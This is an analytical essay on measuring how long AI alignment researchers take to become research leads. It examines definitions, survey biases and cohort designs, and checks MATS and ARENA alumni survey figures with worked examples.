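# Tracking the careers of alignment researchers: surveys, alumni outcomes, public profiles and headcounts

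## What a claim about alignment career timelines needs to be true

AI alignment research is the search for technical ways to make AI systems act as people intend and to keep them from pursuing aims that nobody gave them. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also covers risks such as deliberate misuse. According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research*, the researchers generally work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at universities, or at independent nonprofits.

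Some alignment researchers carry out research that others have chosen, and 80,000 Hours calls them contributors. Others are research leads, defined here as people who choose research questions and direct at least one other person's research without a supervisor setting the direction. The word "independent" causes some confusion, because an independent researcher works outside an employer, usually on a grant or savings, and may well be a beginner.

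The time it takes a newcomer to become a lead matters to both newcomers and employers. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, put it at around five years and conclude that the path looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI sooner. Employers care because leads are the people who can supervise juniors. MATS, which runs a research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and described a shortage of such supervisors as a major bottleneck. People entering in 2026 could ease that shortage by 2028 if training a lead takes two years, but not until 2034 if it takes eight.

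Most published career figures measure retention, the share of a defined group still working in AI safety at a stated date, rather than time to leadership. The headline career figure on the MATS home page, for example, is the share of alumni now working in alignment, transparency and security. It counts an alumnus who directs a team the same as one who runs experiments for somebody else. AI Safety Camp, which organises online research projects, points its donors to the research, jobs and new organisations that have come out of its ten editions, but it also gives no figure for time to leadership.

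### Where newcomers train

Much of the career data comes from organisations that train newcomers, and their programmes range from a few evenings a week to a year or more of full-time research.

A reading course is the lightest kind of training. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. Participants read and write on their own for two or three hours at a time, then join about eight others on an expert-led video call. The course is free and assumes only a basic grasp of how companies train large language models.

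A technical bootcamp teaches engineering skills in person. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) ran its eighth edition in London for five weeks in May and June 2026. Participants programmed in pairs, studied neural networks, how models work internally, reinforcement learning and model evaluations, and finished with a project of their own. ARENA's organisers select participants by coding test and interview, and do not consider it a true entry-level programme.

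Part-time project programmes let people join research teams without moving or giving up a job. At AI Safety Camp, teams worked online from January to April 2026 on projects their leaders had proposed. The leaders reviewed the applications, picked their team members and committed at least ten hours a week.

In a mentored fellowship, a newcomer does full-time research under an established researcher. MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Some receive funding to continue for another 6 to 12 months. The summer 2026 round was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS required no previous experience in AI safety.

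### The five parts of the claim

Nobody can check a claim like "it takes about N years to become a research lead" until someone specifies whom it covers, when the clock starts, which event stops it, how long the observation lasted, and how to treat people who leave. Gleave and his co-authors write that it "typically takes around 5 years" to gain the skills and experience. They offer this as a judgement from experience, without data, and leave several of the five details unspecified.

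A claim about what "typically" happens must specify which group it covers. BlueDot Impact reports training more than 10,000 people since 2022, while MATS reports 631 participants since late 2021. Many people who spend 30 hours of their evenings on a BlueDot course never intend to do research for a living, so the share who end up leading research will differ enormously between the two groups, whatever the quality of the teaching. Gleave means only people who have already made leadership their goal.

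A claim that gives a percentage should also say which group it is a percentage of. If 45 of the 50 diners who reviewed a restaurant liked it, 90 percent of the reviewers were happy, but the restaurant may have served a thousand people that month. At ARENA's eighth edition, 571 people applied, 27 started and 26 finished, and the published survey figures describe the 26 who finished. Losing one person over five weeks hardly matters, but after five years, most of those who started could be out of reach.

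A claim about career timelines needs to specify the entry date, which could be the start of a first course, a fellowship, a grant or a full-time job. For many people, these are years apart. BlueDot Impact presents its course as preparation for fellowships and bootcamps, including MATS and ARENA, so a person who does all three has three possible entry dates before their first job. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants came from AI safety work or another fellowship, so the first day of the bootcamp would be too late an entry date for them. One research manager at MATS, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and worked at Google for 12 years, came to AI safety in early 2024 as a newcomer to the field but hardly a newcomer to research.

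Doctorates make the problem worse, because so many leads have one. 80,000 Hours calls the PhD practically the default for future leads, says it takes four to six years, and warns that applicants may first need a year or two as a research assistant. Someone who needs that extra time finishes the doctorate at year five to eight if we count from the end of their first degree, but at year zero if we count from their first safety job afterwards. Gleave's five years seem to start when the reader begins training for leadership, since he compares them with the time left before transformative AI, but he does not say how much training that reader already has.

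Time to lead runs from the entry date to the first event that counts as leading research, and organisations disagree about what counts. An earlier edition of AI Safety Camp gave the title "Research Lead" to the people in charge of its three-month projects, who could qualify with one year of a PhD or one completed safety programme. By that standard, N could be a research lead. In a job advertisement for a *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, OpenAI asks for at least four years in AI safety. That condition applies to one post at one company, and it doesn't show how long the successful candidate took or how many people with four years' experience never get such a job. Gleave's own criterion is the ability to generate research ideas, filter them and decide how to respond to results. People develop this ability gradually, so a CV doesn't show when they acquired it.

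A claim about career timelines needs to account for how long the observation lasted, because many careers are unfinished when a study ends. Statisticians call such a record right-censored, meaning that the event being timed had not happened when observation ended but may happen later. If the timekeepers at a marathon go home after five hours, they know only that a runner still on the course would need more than five hours to finish.

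Right-censoring affects nearly everyone in the data because the programmes are young. MATS took its first participants in late 2021, and BlueDot Impact dates its teaching from 2022. In October 2026, even the earliest MATS alumni were only approaching five years from the start of their fellowship, so it was too early for almost any of their careers to confirm or refute a claim about five years measured from that date. Leaving out people who have not yet reached leadership makes the average time too short, because those who get there quickly appear in the data first. Counting them as people who never will makes leadership look rarer than it will turn out to be.

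**The claim needs to account for people who leave.** In an invented example, 100 people enter the field. After five years, 30 lead research, 20 are still contributors and 50 have left. "It takes about five years" at best describes the 30. It is badly misleading as a forecast for a newcomer, because the most likely outcome was to leave. The analyst can leave out the 50, count them as people who never led, or treat their records as censored on the day they left. Censoring assumes that they would have done about as well as those who stayed.

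Departures are probably common. Ryan Kidd, a co-founder of MATS, has written that producing a researcher takes a long time, "with a high drop-out rate", though he gave no number. *I'm leaving AI alignment* is a first-person account by someone who spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher, nine months of them funded, before giving up. A survey of people now working in the field would miss this person.

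The resulting error is survivorship bias, which comes from studying only the people who stayed or succeeded. Old houses, for example, seem better built than new ones partly because the bad old houses fell down. This bias is, understandably, very common in recruitment material. *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud* names former mentees who later got good positions, including Cloud himself, who went from mentee to co-mentor in a single MATS round. These cases show that a fast rise is possible, but not how often it happens, because the list doesn't include the total number of mentees.

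### Following a cohort and taking a snapshot

Researchers can collect career histories in two ways, which can give different answers about the same people. A researcher can follow a cohort by fixing a group at entry, such as everyone who began a fellowship in summer 2022, and recording what each member is doing one year later, two years later and so on, wherever they have gone. Or the researcher can take a snapshot, which starts with the people present on a given day and traces their careers backwards.

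Snapshots are far cheaper. In a growing field they also favour fast careers, even if nobody ever leaves. Imagine that 10 people enter in year 0 and that the intake doubles every year after that. Half of each intake become leads after exactly three years and the other half after exactly six, so the true average is 4.5 years. Now take a snapshot at year 6. The intakes of years 0 to 3 (10, 20, 40 and 80 people) have had time to produce their fast leads, 75 in all. Only the first intake has had time to produce its slow ones, of whom there are 5. The average time to lead among the 80 leads present is

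(75 × 3 + 5 × 6) ÷ 80 ≈ 3.2 years.

Every one of those 80 careers is correctly recorded, and the answer is still more than a year too short.

A careless survey question can bias the result in the other direction. If researchers ask current leads how many years they have worked in the field, the answers will include their years as leads. Someone who became a lead after three years and has been one for six will answer nine.

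The MATS retention figure mixes the two designs. It is based on a fixed group, the alumni, which is an advantage over a list of success stories. But it pools people who finished years ago with people who finished recently and have had little time to leave, so the percentage depends partly on how fast the programme has been growing. Reporting each intake separately, at the same interval after it finished, would remove that effect.

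A testable claim would be roughly that, of all the people who began a full-time fellowship in 2022, half were directing another person's research within N years of their first day, counting those who left the field as not having led. This is clumsier than "about five years", and there may be no such N, because fewer than half may ever lead. Estimating time to lead from incomplete careers requires special methods, but they all need an entry date and a stopping event for each person.

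### Four kinds of data

An alumni survey lets a training programme ask a known group, its former participants, directly about dates and responsibilities, but it depends on people answering. If those who answer differ from those who don't, the results suffer from non-response bias. Alumni who have left AI safety have less reason to reply to a programme that trained them for it, so a survey with many missing answers will tend to overstate retention, and probably leadership as well.

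A profile analysis codes people's careers from LinkedIn pages, personal websites and other public sources. It doesn't depend on anyone answering a survey, but some people keep their pages more up to date than others, and a job title often doesn't show who chose the research question.

Surveys of researchers and employers cover people's own experience in the field or whom organisations want to hire. I include the MATS interviews in this category, which MATS presents as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. Such evidence can show what employers require of a lead, but not how long anyone took to meet those requirements.

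Headcounts estimate how many people work in the field at a given date, sometimes in full-time equivalents (FTE), which count two half-time researchers as one. They do not track individual careers, so they cannot show a time to lead. They do set an upper limit on estimates of the field's experience. If the field has doubled in size in two years, at most half of its present members were in it two years ago.

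## How "independent research lead" is defined and observed

The field has no agreed definition of a research lead, and even related career guides differ. Rogers-Smith, in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), describes leads as people who propose and lead research projects, a description taken mostly from a careers FAQ by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. Under this definition a lead can work alone, because Rogers-Smith lists taking on students only as an extra duty of professors. 80,000 Hours thanks Rogers-Smith for help with its guide, but describes a lead as someone who proposes projects, manages a team and sets direction. A theorist who works alone on her own questions therefore counts as a lead under the first definition but not the second.

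Rogers-Smith also warns that the work of leads and contributors overlaps. Leads need some skill in carrying out projects, and contributors need some skill in deciding how a project should continue. A research engineer can move towards a lead role gradually, so anyone dating the change has to choose an event to mark it.

### Independence as employment and as ability

Many records show whether someone works outside an employer, but few show whether they can work without direction.

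In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 29 percent of respondents chose the answer "Conducting alignment research independently". MATS added them to the 49 percent who were working or interning on alignment or control, to count 78 percent as still doing alignment work. Combining the groups is reasonable for measuring retention, but the answer doesn't show whether the 29 percent chose their own research questions or directed anyone else.

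Independent researchers can have mentors. When MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 round what they might otherwise have done, 24 percent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13 percent mentioned independent research with one. Funders may prefer independent researchers to follow somebody else's agenda. For MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior figures and reported that funders wanted more proposals within a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas.

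Independence as an ability is much harder to record. Participants in MATS's summer 2023 round rated their improvement at independently iterating on a research direction at 7.0 out of 10 on average. These self-ratings don't show what level anyone reached. MATS reviewers also score applicants for research independence, separately from publications and technical execution, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*

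The ability to lead research independently can be hard to judge even for people who work closely with a newcomer, and a LinkedIn page provides far less evidence of it. In interviews in late 2025, organisations told MATS that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

### Six markers of leadership

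Outsiders can rarely see who chose a research question, so they have to infer leadership from what careers leave on record.

| Marker | Record that shows it | Date the record gives |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | LinkedIn pages, CVs, staff pages | Start of the title, if the person lists promotions separately |
| Supervising or mentoring | Fellowship mentor lists, student lists, CVs | Start of the round or of the student's project |
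| Setting an agenda | Published agendas, proposals, team pages | Publication, often well after work began |
| Grant as principal investigator | Funders' grant lists, CVs | Award or start of the grant |
| Senior authorship | Author lists and contribution statements | Publication, after most of the work is over |
| Founding an organisation | Company registers, websites, funding announcements | Registration, launch or first funding |

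**Job titles** are the easiest marker to collect, but organisations use them inconsistently. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, advertised a post called *Research Lead* (2026) for someone to develop a research agenda and to build, direct and mentor a team to carry it out. AI Safety Camp didn't require the "Research Leads" it recruited for 2025 to have an original idea. It then announced some of them as "Project Leads", and used that title to recruit for 2026. A search for "Research Lead" would therefore group a three-month volunteer-style role with a senior post, and could miss people who did the same camp role a year later.

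Other leads have titles that reveal little. According to Anthropic's *Join the team*, research and engineering hires all share the title "Member of Technical Staff". Some listings in Anthropic's *Join our team* include levels, such as "Senior Research Scientist" and "Staff Research Engineer", but a level doesn't show who chose the research question either. Rogers-Smith reports that both Research Scientists and Research Engineers at DeepMind could lead projects if they convinced their manager and collaborators, but that the company explicitly expected this only of the scientists. Treating every DeepMind scientist as a lead would include some who had never led a project and miss engineers who had. FAR.AI's *Research Scientist* post is mainly for someone to take responsibility for existing agendas.

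**Supervising or mentoring** is closer to what employers say they lack, but some people supervise very early in their careers. *AIxBio Research Managers* advertises a part-time "research leadership role" in which early-career researchers guide five to eight fellowship projects. Senior managers may supervise many researchers without choosing what they study. FAR.AI wants its *Head of Engineering (Research)* to set up systems for managing people and projects while the technical staff grows from 15 to 30. Even an established mentor may let the junior person choose the research question. At MATS, advisors select mentors and mentors select fellows, but the fellows often select the specific projects.

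Mentor lists also leave out people who were willing to mentor but didn't get a place. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked MATS for 223 fellows, when MATS expected to accept 80. Someone MATS turned down may have been ready to lead well before their first recorded mentee. Supervision inside companies is even harder to see. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that managers at OpenAI have 10 to 20 people under them, and he believes one at Anthropic had 18. With so few formal managers, colleagues who aren't listed as supervisors on any organisation chart probably do much of the day-to-day direction of junior researchers.

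**Setting an agenda** is what many people mean by leading research, but publishing an agenda doesn't prove that someone leads research. One interviewee complained to yams and colleagues about the number of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. Having other people work on the agenda under its creator's direction is better evidence of leadership. An analyst who relied on publications would also miss agendas that companies keep internal, and would date many others too late.

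**A grant held as principal investigator** normally makes its holder responsible for a project's scientific direction, and some studies of other sciences use a first major grant as a sign of independence. In AI safety, grants to individuals can also pay for training. Rogers-Smith tells newcomers that they can apply for funding to replicate existing papers, which is a good exercise but doesn't require a research question of their own. In a 2025 MATS alumni survey, ten respondents had last taken part in the fourth round, and nine of them reported receiving funding since the programme. Respondents chose whether to answer, and the survey didn't establish that they were principal investigators, but the result suggests that having received a grant won't distinguish leads from other active researchers. Company employees can also lead large teams without applying for a grant.

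**Senior authorship** in machine learning usually means being the last author, as the first author has typically done most of the work. Counting first authors would include people at the start of their careers. Rogers-Smith suggests that a first-author workshop paper is roughly what an applicant needs before beginning a PhD at a top-20 programme. It would also include engineers, who are often first authors at Anthropic. The last author is more likely to be the research lead, but may have contributed advice or funding rather than direction, and some teams order names differently. Counting last authors also leaves out leads who publish little. FAR.AI, for example, tells applicants for its lead post that publications are useful but that it judges success by whether AI labs and governments change how they act.

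Even **founding an organisation** can be hard to date. Some accounts call Kidd a co-founder of MATS. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he didn't co-found it but joined the team after taking part in the pilot round, and that he and a colleague later "kind of refounded" it as a separate nonprofit. Someone can also found a research organisation before directing anyone. Kidd said on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that big funders often give a new nonprofit three to six months of seed money to get a first version going. Founders of training or operations organisations may never choose a research question. An analyst who counted only founders would also miss everyone who leads a team at an organisation someone else started.

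### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

To describe what employers wanted, yams and colleagues divided AI safety talent into three archetypes. They stress that few people fit just one, and that experienced researchers are often hard to classify.

A Connector links theoretical ideas about AI risk to experiments and chooses between research directions based on an original view of the problem. Examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. An Iterator runs experiments in quick succession, using each result to decide what to try next. Ethan Perez is the central example. An Amplifier can do useful research but is best at communication and at managing people and projects.

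None of these archetypes is the same as a research lead. Experienced Connectors are the most obvious candidates, because many small organisations form around one Connector's ideas. But an inexperienced Connector may have a research agenda and nobody to direct. The authors say pure Connectors often take a long time to produce useful work, because they must first absorb many conceptual models and test their ideas in discussion with others.

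Iterators can contribute much earlier. With experience, many develop the judgement to choose their own questions, but yams and colleagues caution that some "may never lead teams of their own". An Iterator's time to a first contribution is therefore a different measure from their time to lead.

Amplifiers are the hardest to classify, because they may manage several researchers while acting as deputy to someone with better judgement about which questions are worth pursuing. Several growing organisations had looked for an Amplifier who also had strong research vision, but found that people with such vision tended to be worse at compromise. They decided to hire for management skills and leave research direction to their existing leaders.

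The choice of marker can therefore greatly change the number of leads. In a comment on the post, one of its authors said that many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. That group of about 60 has at least 10 leads if managing researchers makes someone a lead, but may have only one or two if the marker is setting the agenda.

The same ambiguity affects claims that the field lacks leaders. yams and colleagues set out to investigate the claim that research leadership was AI safety's main bottleneck, and found it only partly accurate. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations. Even there, soft skills often mattered more than high-level insight, and many of the missing "leads" were managers.

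AI automation may change what employers want from a lead while people are still training to become one. Most of the technical organisations in MATS's late 2025 interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more routine experimental work. Organisations also expected demand to shift within two to five years from junior people who carry out technical work towards research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to coordinate AI systems. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that he expected Amplifiers to be the most sought-after archetype in the next year or two, a personal prediction based on how he expected AI to progress.

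MATS's interviewees predict that choosing good questions will become the scarcer skill, while Kidd predicts that it will be managing people. Either way, someone who entered the field in 2022 and becomes a lead in 2028 may do a rather different job from people who were leads in 2022. If an analyst changed the definition to match, people could appear to become leads faster or slower even though they were learning at the same rate.

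### One career with six answers

An invented researcher, Ana, joins a reading course in January 2021 and a full-time fellowship in January 2022. In January 2023 she receives a grant to do research alone. She takes on her first mentee in January 2025, and an organisation gives her the title of team lead in January 2026. Her time to lead depends on which events the analyst picks as the start and the end.

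| Entry date | To solo grant | To first mentee | To team-lead title |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading course, January 2021 | 2 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| Fellowship, January 2022 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years |

A training programme could accurately report that Ana became an "independent researcher" one year after starting her fellowship, and a career adviser could accurately tell newcomers that she needed five years to become a team lead. Both statements describe the same career, but the milestones are different. Averaging over a thousand people like her would therefore make each figure more precise without bringing the two closer together.

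The one-year answer is the most misleading, because Ana's grant shows only that a funder paid her to do research. She may have been testing her own idea or following a plan written by her former mentor. In a retention study she would count as a success in 2023, 2024 and 2025, although she didn't direct anyone else's research until 2025.

The five-year answer has a different problem, which is that the dates alone don't show whether Ana was leading research independently in January 2025. If she was already choosing questions and directing her mentee's work then, the title came a year late. If her supervisor was still deciding what she and her mentee should study, January 2025 is too early to count her as independent, and the title may have come at about the right time.

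### The working definition

The working definition requires a lead both to choose research questions and to direct someone else's research, which prevents the most common classification errors. Solo grant holders don't count until they direct someone else's research, and Amplifiers don't count if they manage work on questions that others chose. A PhD student who helps an undergraduate with part of a professor's project doesn't count either.

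The definition also suits employers who are short of supervisors. Someone who does excellent work alone doesn't ease that shortage, though they may be just as valuable to the field.

To apply the definition, an analyst needs evidence that a person both chose the research questions and directed someone. Time to lead ends on the first date when both were true. For Ana, that date is January 2025 if she was already choosing her own questions, so her time to lead is four years from the course or three from the fellowship. A mentor list or a CV could supply the date, but to find out who chose the questions, the analyst would probably have to ask Ana or someone who worked with her.

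Nearly everyone in an organisation has a boss, so the definition depends on what "without a supervisor setting the direction" means. A DeepMind researcher who proposes a project and persuades a manager to approve it has still chosen the question, unlike one whose manager assigns it. Many cases will fall in between, and two people classifying the same career could reasonably disagree.

The definition sets no minimum for how long or how well someone leads, so an AI Safety Camp project lead who chooses a question and guides a team for three months can qualify. An analyst who wants a stricter definition could require a year of full-time leadership, and should then report how much the result changes.

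The definition is strict in another respect, because it excludes theorists who set influential agendas without supervising anyone, and researchers who direct many AI agents but no people. The second case would have seemed unlikely when MATS took its first participants in 2021, but it could become common if the organisations MATS interviewed are right about automation. Analysts would then need to count such researchers separately.

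## Alumni surveys by training programmes

Training programmes are best placed to measure time to lead, because they know when each participant started and can ask what happened next. MATS and ARENA have mostly asked alumni what they are doing now, what they have published and how much the programme helped. The results are useful evidence about retention, though with large gaps. They don't include the dates when alumni began to lead research, so they can't be used to calculate time to lead.

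### How answers become a headline figure

Organisers first decide which cohorts to survey and how long to wait after the programme ends. Waiting gives people time to find work, but also time to change their email address or lose interest. ARENA surveys participants on the last day of the course, while they are all still there, and in June 2026 all 26 responded. MATS contacted one group about five months after they finished, and half responded. For its main alumni survey, it contacted people between several months and about two years after their programme, and 46 percent responded.

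After its summer 2023 round, MATS said that a participant's research and career are difficult to judge until 3 to 12 months after the programme. It therefore left these outcomes out of its review of the round and began surveying alumni of earlier rounds.

In the main survey, MATS asked alumni to choose a category for their current work and describe it in their own words. It also asked about job applications, publications and other achievements, and how MATS had contributed to each. It then asked them to spend no more than five minutes describing their career plans.

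The analysts calculate the share of respondents in each category and decide which categories to add together for the headline figure. Some careers fit the categories badly, so whether these respondents count as "doing alignment research" depends on which box they ticked. One was a postdoc working on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Another was working on an AI Safety Camp project and had just finished an introductory fellowship.

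### MATS's 2024 survey

In early to mid 2024, 72 alumni of MATS's first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, completed the survey. Of these, 78 percent (about 56 people) were still doing alignment work. Thirty-five were working or interning on alignment or control, and 21 were researching independently.

MATS let respondents tick more than one category. For example, some staff on safety teams at AI companies ticked both alignment and capabilities (work on making AI systems more powerful). Adding the 49 percent and the 29 percent is therefore correct only if nobody ticked both "working/interning" and "independently". MATS's wording suggests that nobody did, but MATS doesn't state this explicitly.

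Since MATS, 54 percent of the 72 respondents (39 people) had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64 percent had accepted an offer. MATS didn't publish how many gave details, but even if all 39 did, only about 25 respondents had accepted a job this way. That is compatible with the 78 percent, because many of the others were doing independent research, studying for a doctorate or working in jobs they already had.

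Publishing was more common. Since starting the programme, 68 percent had published alignment research, most often on the online forum LessWrong (45 percent), where much informal alignment research appears. Posting there doesn't require peer review or a supervisor's approval, so a post shows that someone is active but not how senior they are.

Respondents also differed in education. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40 percent, a master's for 40 percent and a PhD for 20 percent, so using the first day at MATS as the entry date means starting the count at very different career stages.

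The written answers show that the headline result covers people in very different situations. One respondent was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford. Another, who sounds like a research lead, was spending nearly all their time on research, "team building at [my organization], and providing mentorship". A third had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had started to doubt that they would have much impact.

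In 2024, it would have been too early to ask most alumni about leadership, even directly, because the first of them had started only about two and a half years earlier.

### A correction from 7 percent to 1.4 percent

MATS first reported that 7 percent of respondents were working or interning on AI capabilities, then corrected the figure to 1.4 percent. The 7 percent presumably came from the five such people it had originally listed, since five out of 72 is 6.9 percent.

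Two of the five hadn't completed MATS before winter 2023–24, so they didn't belong in a survey of the first four programmes. Another two were eligible but first filled in the survey in September 2024, after MATS had frozen the data for its statistics. That left one person out of 72, or 1.4 percent.

MATS also calculated the share with the two late respondents added to both the numerator and the denominator, which gives 3 out of 74, or 4.1 percent. MATS considered this figure misleading because the 74 leaves out several other alumni who also answered in or after September 2024. Adding only the late respondents who work on capabilities overstates their share.

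The original figure was wrong because not all five people in the numerator were in the denominator. Anyone counting leads among alumni could easily make the same mistake. A programme that hears that a former participant now runs a team may count that person as a success without checking whether they answered the survey, finished the programme or belonged to the cohorts in question. With only 72 respondents, each such mistake adds 1.4 percentage points.

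### The alumni who did not answer

If the 72 respondents are 46 percent of the alumni, there were about 156 alumni, and about 84 didn't answer. The share of all alumni still doing alignment work depends on what those 84 were doing.

| Assumption about the 84 non-respondents | Alumni in alignment work | Share of all 156 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None were in alignment work | 56 | 36% |
| They stayed at half the respondents' rate | 89 | 57% |
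| They stayed at the same rate | 121 | 78% |
| All were in alignment work | 140 | 90% |

Anyone who quotes 78 percent as the share of MATS alumni in the field assumes that non-respondents were as likely to be in the field as respondents. The survey alone is compatible with anything from 36 to 90 percent. This range covers every answer the non-respondents could have given, whereas a pollster's margin of error covers only the chance variation in a random sample.

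The two extremes are very unlikely. It is fairly safe to say that most alumni were still doing alignment work. This is true if more than 22 of the 84 non-respondents were, which is 26 percent of them, or a third of the respondents' rate, and it would be surprising if fewer had stayed. It is much less certain that more than three-quarters of alumni stayed, because that would be false if non-respondents were even slightly more likely than respondents to have left.

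Alumni who had left alignment work were probably underrepresented among the respondents, since they had less reason to answer. The September 2024 replies fit this explanation. At least two of the late respondents were working on capabilities, compared with one of the 72 who answered in time, and survey researchers often use late respondents as a rough guide to people who never answer. This is weak evidence, because MATS didn't say how many people answered late, and the two may also have been working on safety.

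The direction of the bias is less clear for leadership. Someone who runs a team may be too busy for a long questionnaire, while someone looking for work has a reason to stay in touch. In the survey, 39 percent of respondents said they would benefit from job recommendations. Non-response could also matter far more for a rarer outcome. If MATS had asked about leadership and 10 of the 72 respondents had said they were leads, the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 6 to 60 percent.

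The most direct way to narrow the range is to find out what the missing alumni are doing. MATS said it was separately tracing where each alumnus ended up, because the survey data were incomplete but the information was usually public. Finding 60 of the 84 missing alumni would narrow the range from 54 percentage points to 15. Others have since tried this on a larger scale, and *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of several fellowships.

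Public profiles are less useful for tracking leadership, so getting more alumni to answer the survey would also help. MATS could pick 20 of the 84 non-respondents at random and keep contacting them by email, by phone and through friends until nearly all had replied. If this succeeded, the estimate for all alumni would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and MATS could ask those 20 whether and when they began directing other people's research.

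MATS could also compare respondents with non-respondents using what it already knew about both, such as their degrees and which round they attended. If alumni of the earliest round had answered less often, MATS could give more weight to those who did answer. But weighting can't correct for differences that MATS never recorded, the most important being whether people had left the field.

A 46 percent response rate is respectable by university standards. The University of Twente's *UT alumni quickly find their way into the labour market* reports that 12.7 percent of the university's alumni responded to the 2025 Dutch national survey. The University of Michigan School of Information's *2026 MADS Employment Report* (2026) covers 150 graduates of an online master's. The school knew what 33 percent of them were doing, even after including those it had heard about by means other than a survey response.

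Universities also have some good practices that AI safety programmes could copy. Manning CICS, the computing college at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, combines survey answers with information from other sources in its *Destination Report*, and finalises the results six months after graduation. The University of Mount Union's *First Destination Survey* (2026) puts a "knowledge rate" of 84.0 percent directly above a career outcomes rate of 98.8 percent, so readers can see that the university doesn't know what about a sixth of its graduates are doing. MATS also gave its response rate at the top of its report, but the 78 percent figure is easy to quote without the response rate.

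### Five months after a MATS extension

MATS collected more detail from a smaller group. After the ten-week winter 2023–24 programme, 50 participants applied to continue their research for another four months, and MATS accepted 36. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, so those accepted were probably more likely to stay in the field than MATS participants in general. The extension ended in late July 2024, and by early December MATS had surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36.

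Eleven of the 18 (61 percent) were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three were unemployed. The same bounds as before put the share of all 36 working full-time on AI safety between 31 and 81 percent. The follow-up was therefore no more conclusive than the larger survey, even though MATS had contacted people much sooner after they finished.

The follow-up used better categories, however. The main survey counted unpaid independent alignment researchers towards the 78 percent. In the follow-up, MATS separated full-time from partial safety work and counted people as employed only if they had a paid position. This matters to newcomers, who might accept several years of low pay on the way to leading research but still need some income to live on.

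With only 18 respondents, a small error in the write-up changes the percentages a lot. MATS's summary puts 6 percent of respondents (one person) at technical safety organisations, but a later passage puts about 17 percent (three people) at established organisations. The higher figure seems more likely, because the groups then add up to 18: six independent researchers, four PhD students, three people at organisations, one founder, one person gaining experience in industry and the three who were unemployed.

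MATS also gave two versions of a publication figure. According to the summary, 75 percent of participants published their results, and 57 percent of those had work accepted at a conference, which would be 43 percent of the whole group, or about 15 people. Further down, the 57 percent refers to the whole group, which would be about 21 people.

Participants' plans did not reliably predict what they did next. Near the end of the extension, 16 participants, most based in London, told MATS what they hoped to do. Almost all put a job at an existing organisation as their first or second choice. When MATS compared plans with outcomes, it found no clear case of someone who had aimed for a frontier AI company and got a job there. One person joined such a company, but not to work on safety. Those who planned to start or continue a PhD more often did so.

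Five months is a short time to find a job in a small field, and MATS noted that careers often take longer to develop. It also acknowledged the small sample and possible response bias, but said the findings matched what its staff had observed and heard informally from alumni. This is a weak check, because staff probably hear most from the same alumni who are most likely to answer a survey.

MATS didn't report in the follow-up whether anyone was directing other people's research, so it provides little evidence about leadership. Many participants were still worried about getting a first job. At least 60 percent of those in the earlier survey mentioned concerns about their technical readiness, including the three to five years of engineering experience they believed top companies required.

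### ARENA's last-day surveys

ARENA surveys participants before they go home, so nearly all of them respond, but their careers have hardly changed by then. The table shows what ARENA reported for its four most recent cohorts.

| Cohort | Participants | Confirmed full-time posts | In hiring processes | Applying | Planning to apply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 8 | not given | 13 | 6 |
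| ARENA 6.0, September–October 2025 | 27 | 4 | at least 2 | 15 | 8 |
| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | none reported | 4 | 14 | 11 |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Some people appear in more than one column. In cohort 6.0, for example, one of the four with a confirmed post was also applying or planning to apply elsewhere. For cohort 7.0, the table follows ARENA's detailed results, but ARENA's summary counts 24 people in the last two columns instead of 25, apparently because one participant worked part-time on alignment and didn't want a full-time job. ARENA reported a similar pattern for an earlier cohort in autumn 2024, with four participants in full-time roles and another 24 of the 33 applying or planning to apply.

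Most of the 18 people with confirmed posts in the table had their offers before ARENA began. This was true of all six in cohort 8.0 and most of the eight in cohort 5.0, who took the course largely to prepare for those jobs. At most seven of the 110 participants could therefore have found a full-time post during their five weeks at ARENA. The true number may be lower, because the four confirmed posts in cohort 6.0 include offers to continue existing work.

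A confirmed post can also be a training position, such as a doctorate. ARENA reports that the offers in cohort 5.0 were mainly for research scientists and doctoral students. Each counts as one confirmed post, although a new doctoral student may be years further from leading research than a research scientist.

About 80 of the 110 participants were applying for AI safety jobs or planning to, but the MATS extension suggests that many would end up doing something else. ARENA could find out by asking the participants again, but its reports on these cohorts include no later follow-up. ARENA expects the results for cohort 8.0 to become clearer over the following months as people hear back from employers.

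Unless a programme follows up with its alumni, outsiders hear mostly about the successful ones. Liza Tennant took part in ARENA 5.0 in spring 2025 and returned that September as a guest speaker from Google DeepMind. But she already had experience when she took the course, having come from a PhD at University College London. She even gave her own cohort a guest talk on reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by trial and error. Her success also doesn't show what happened to the other 27 participants.

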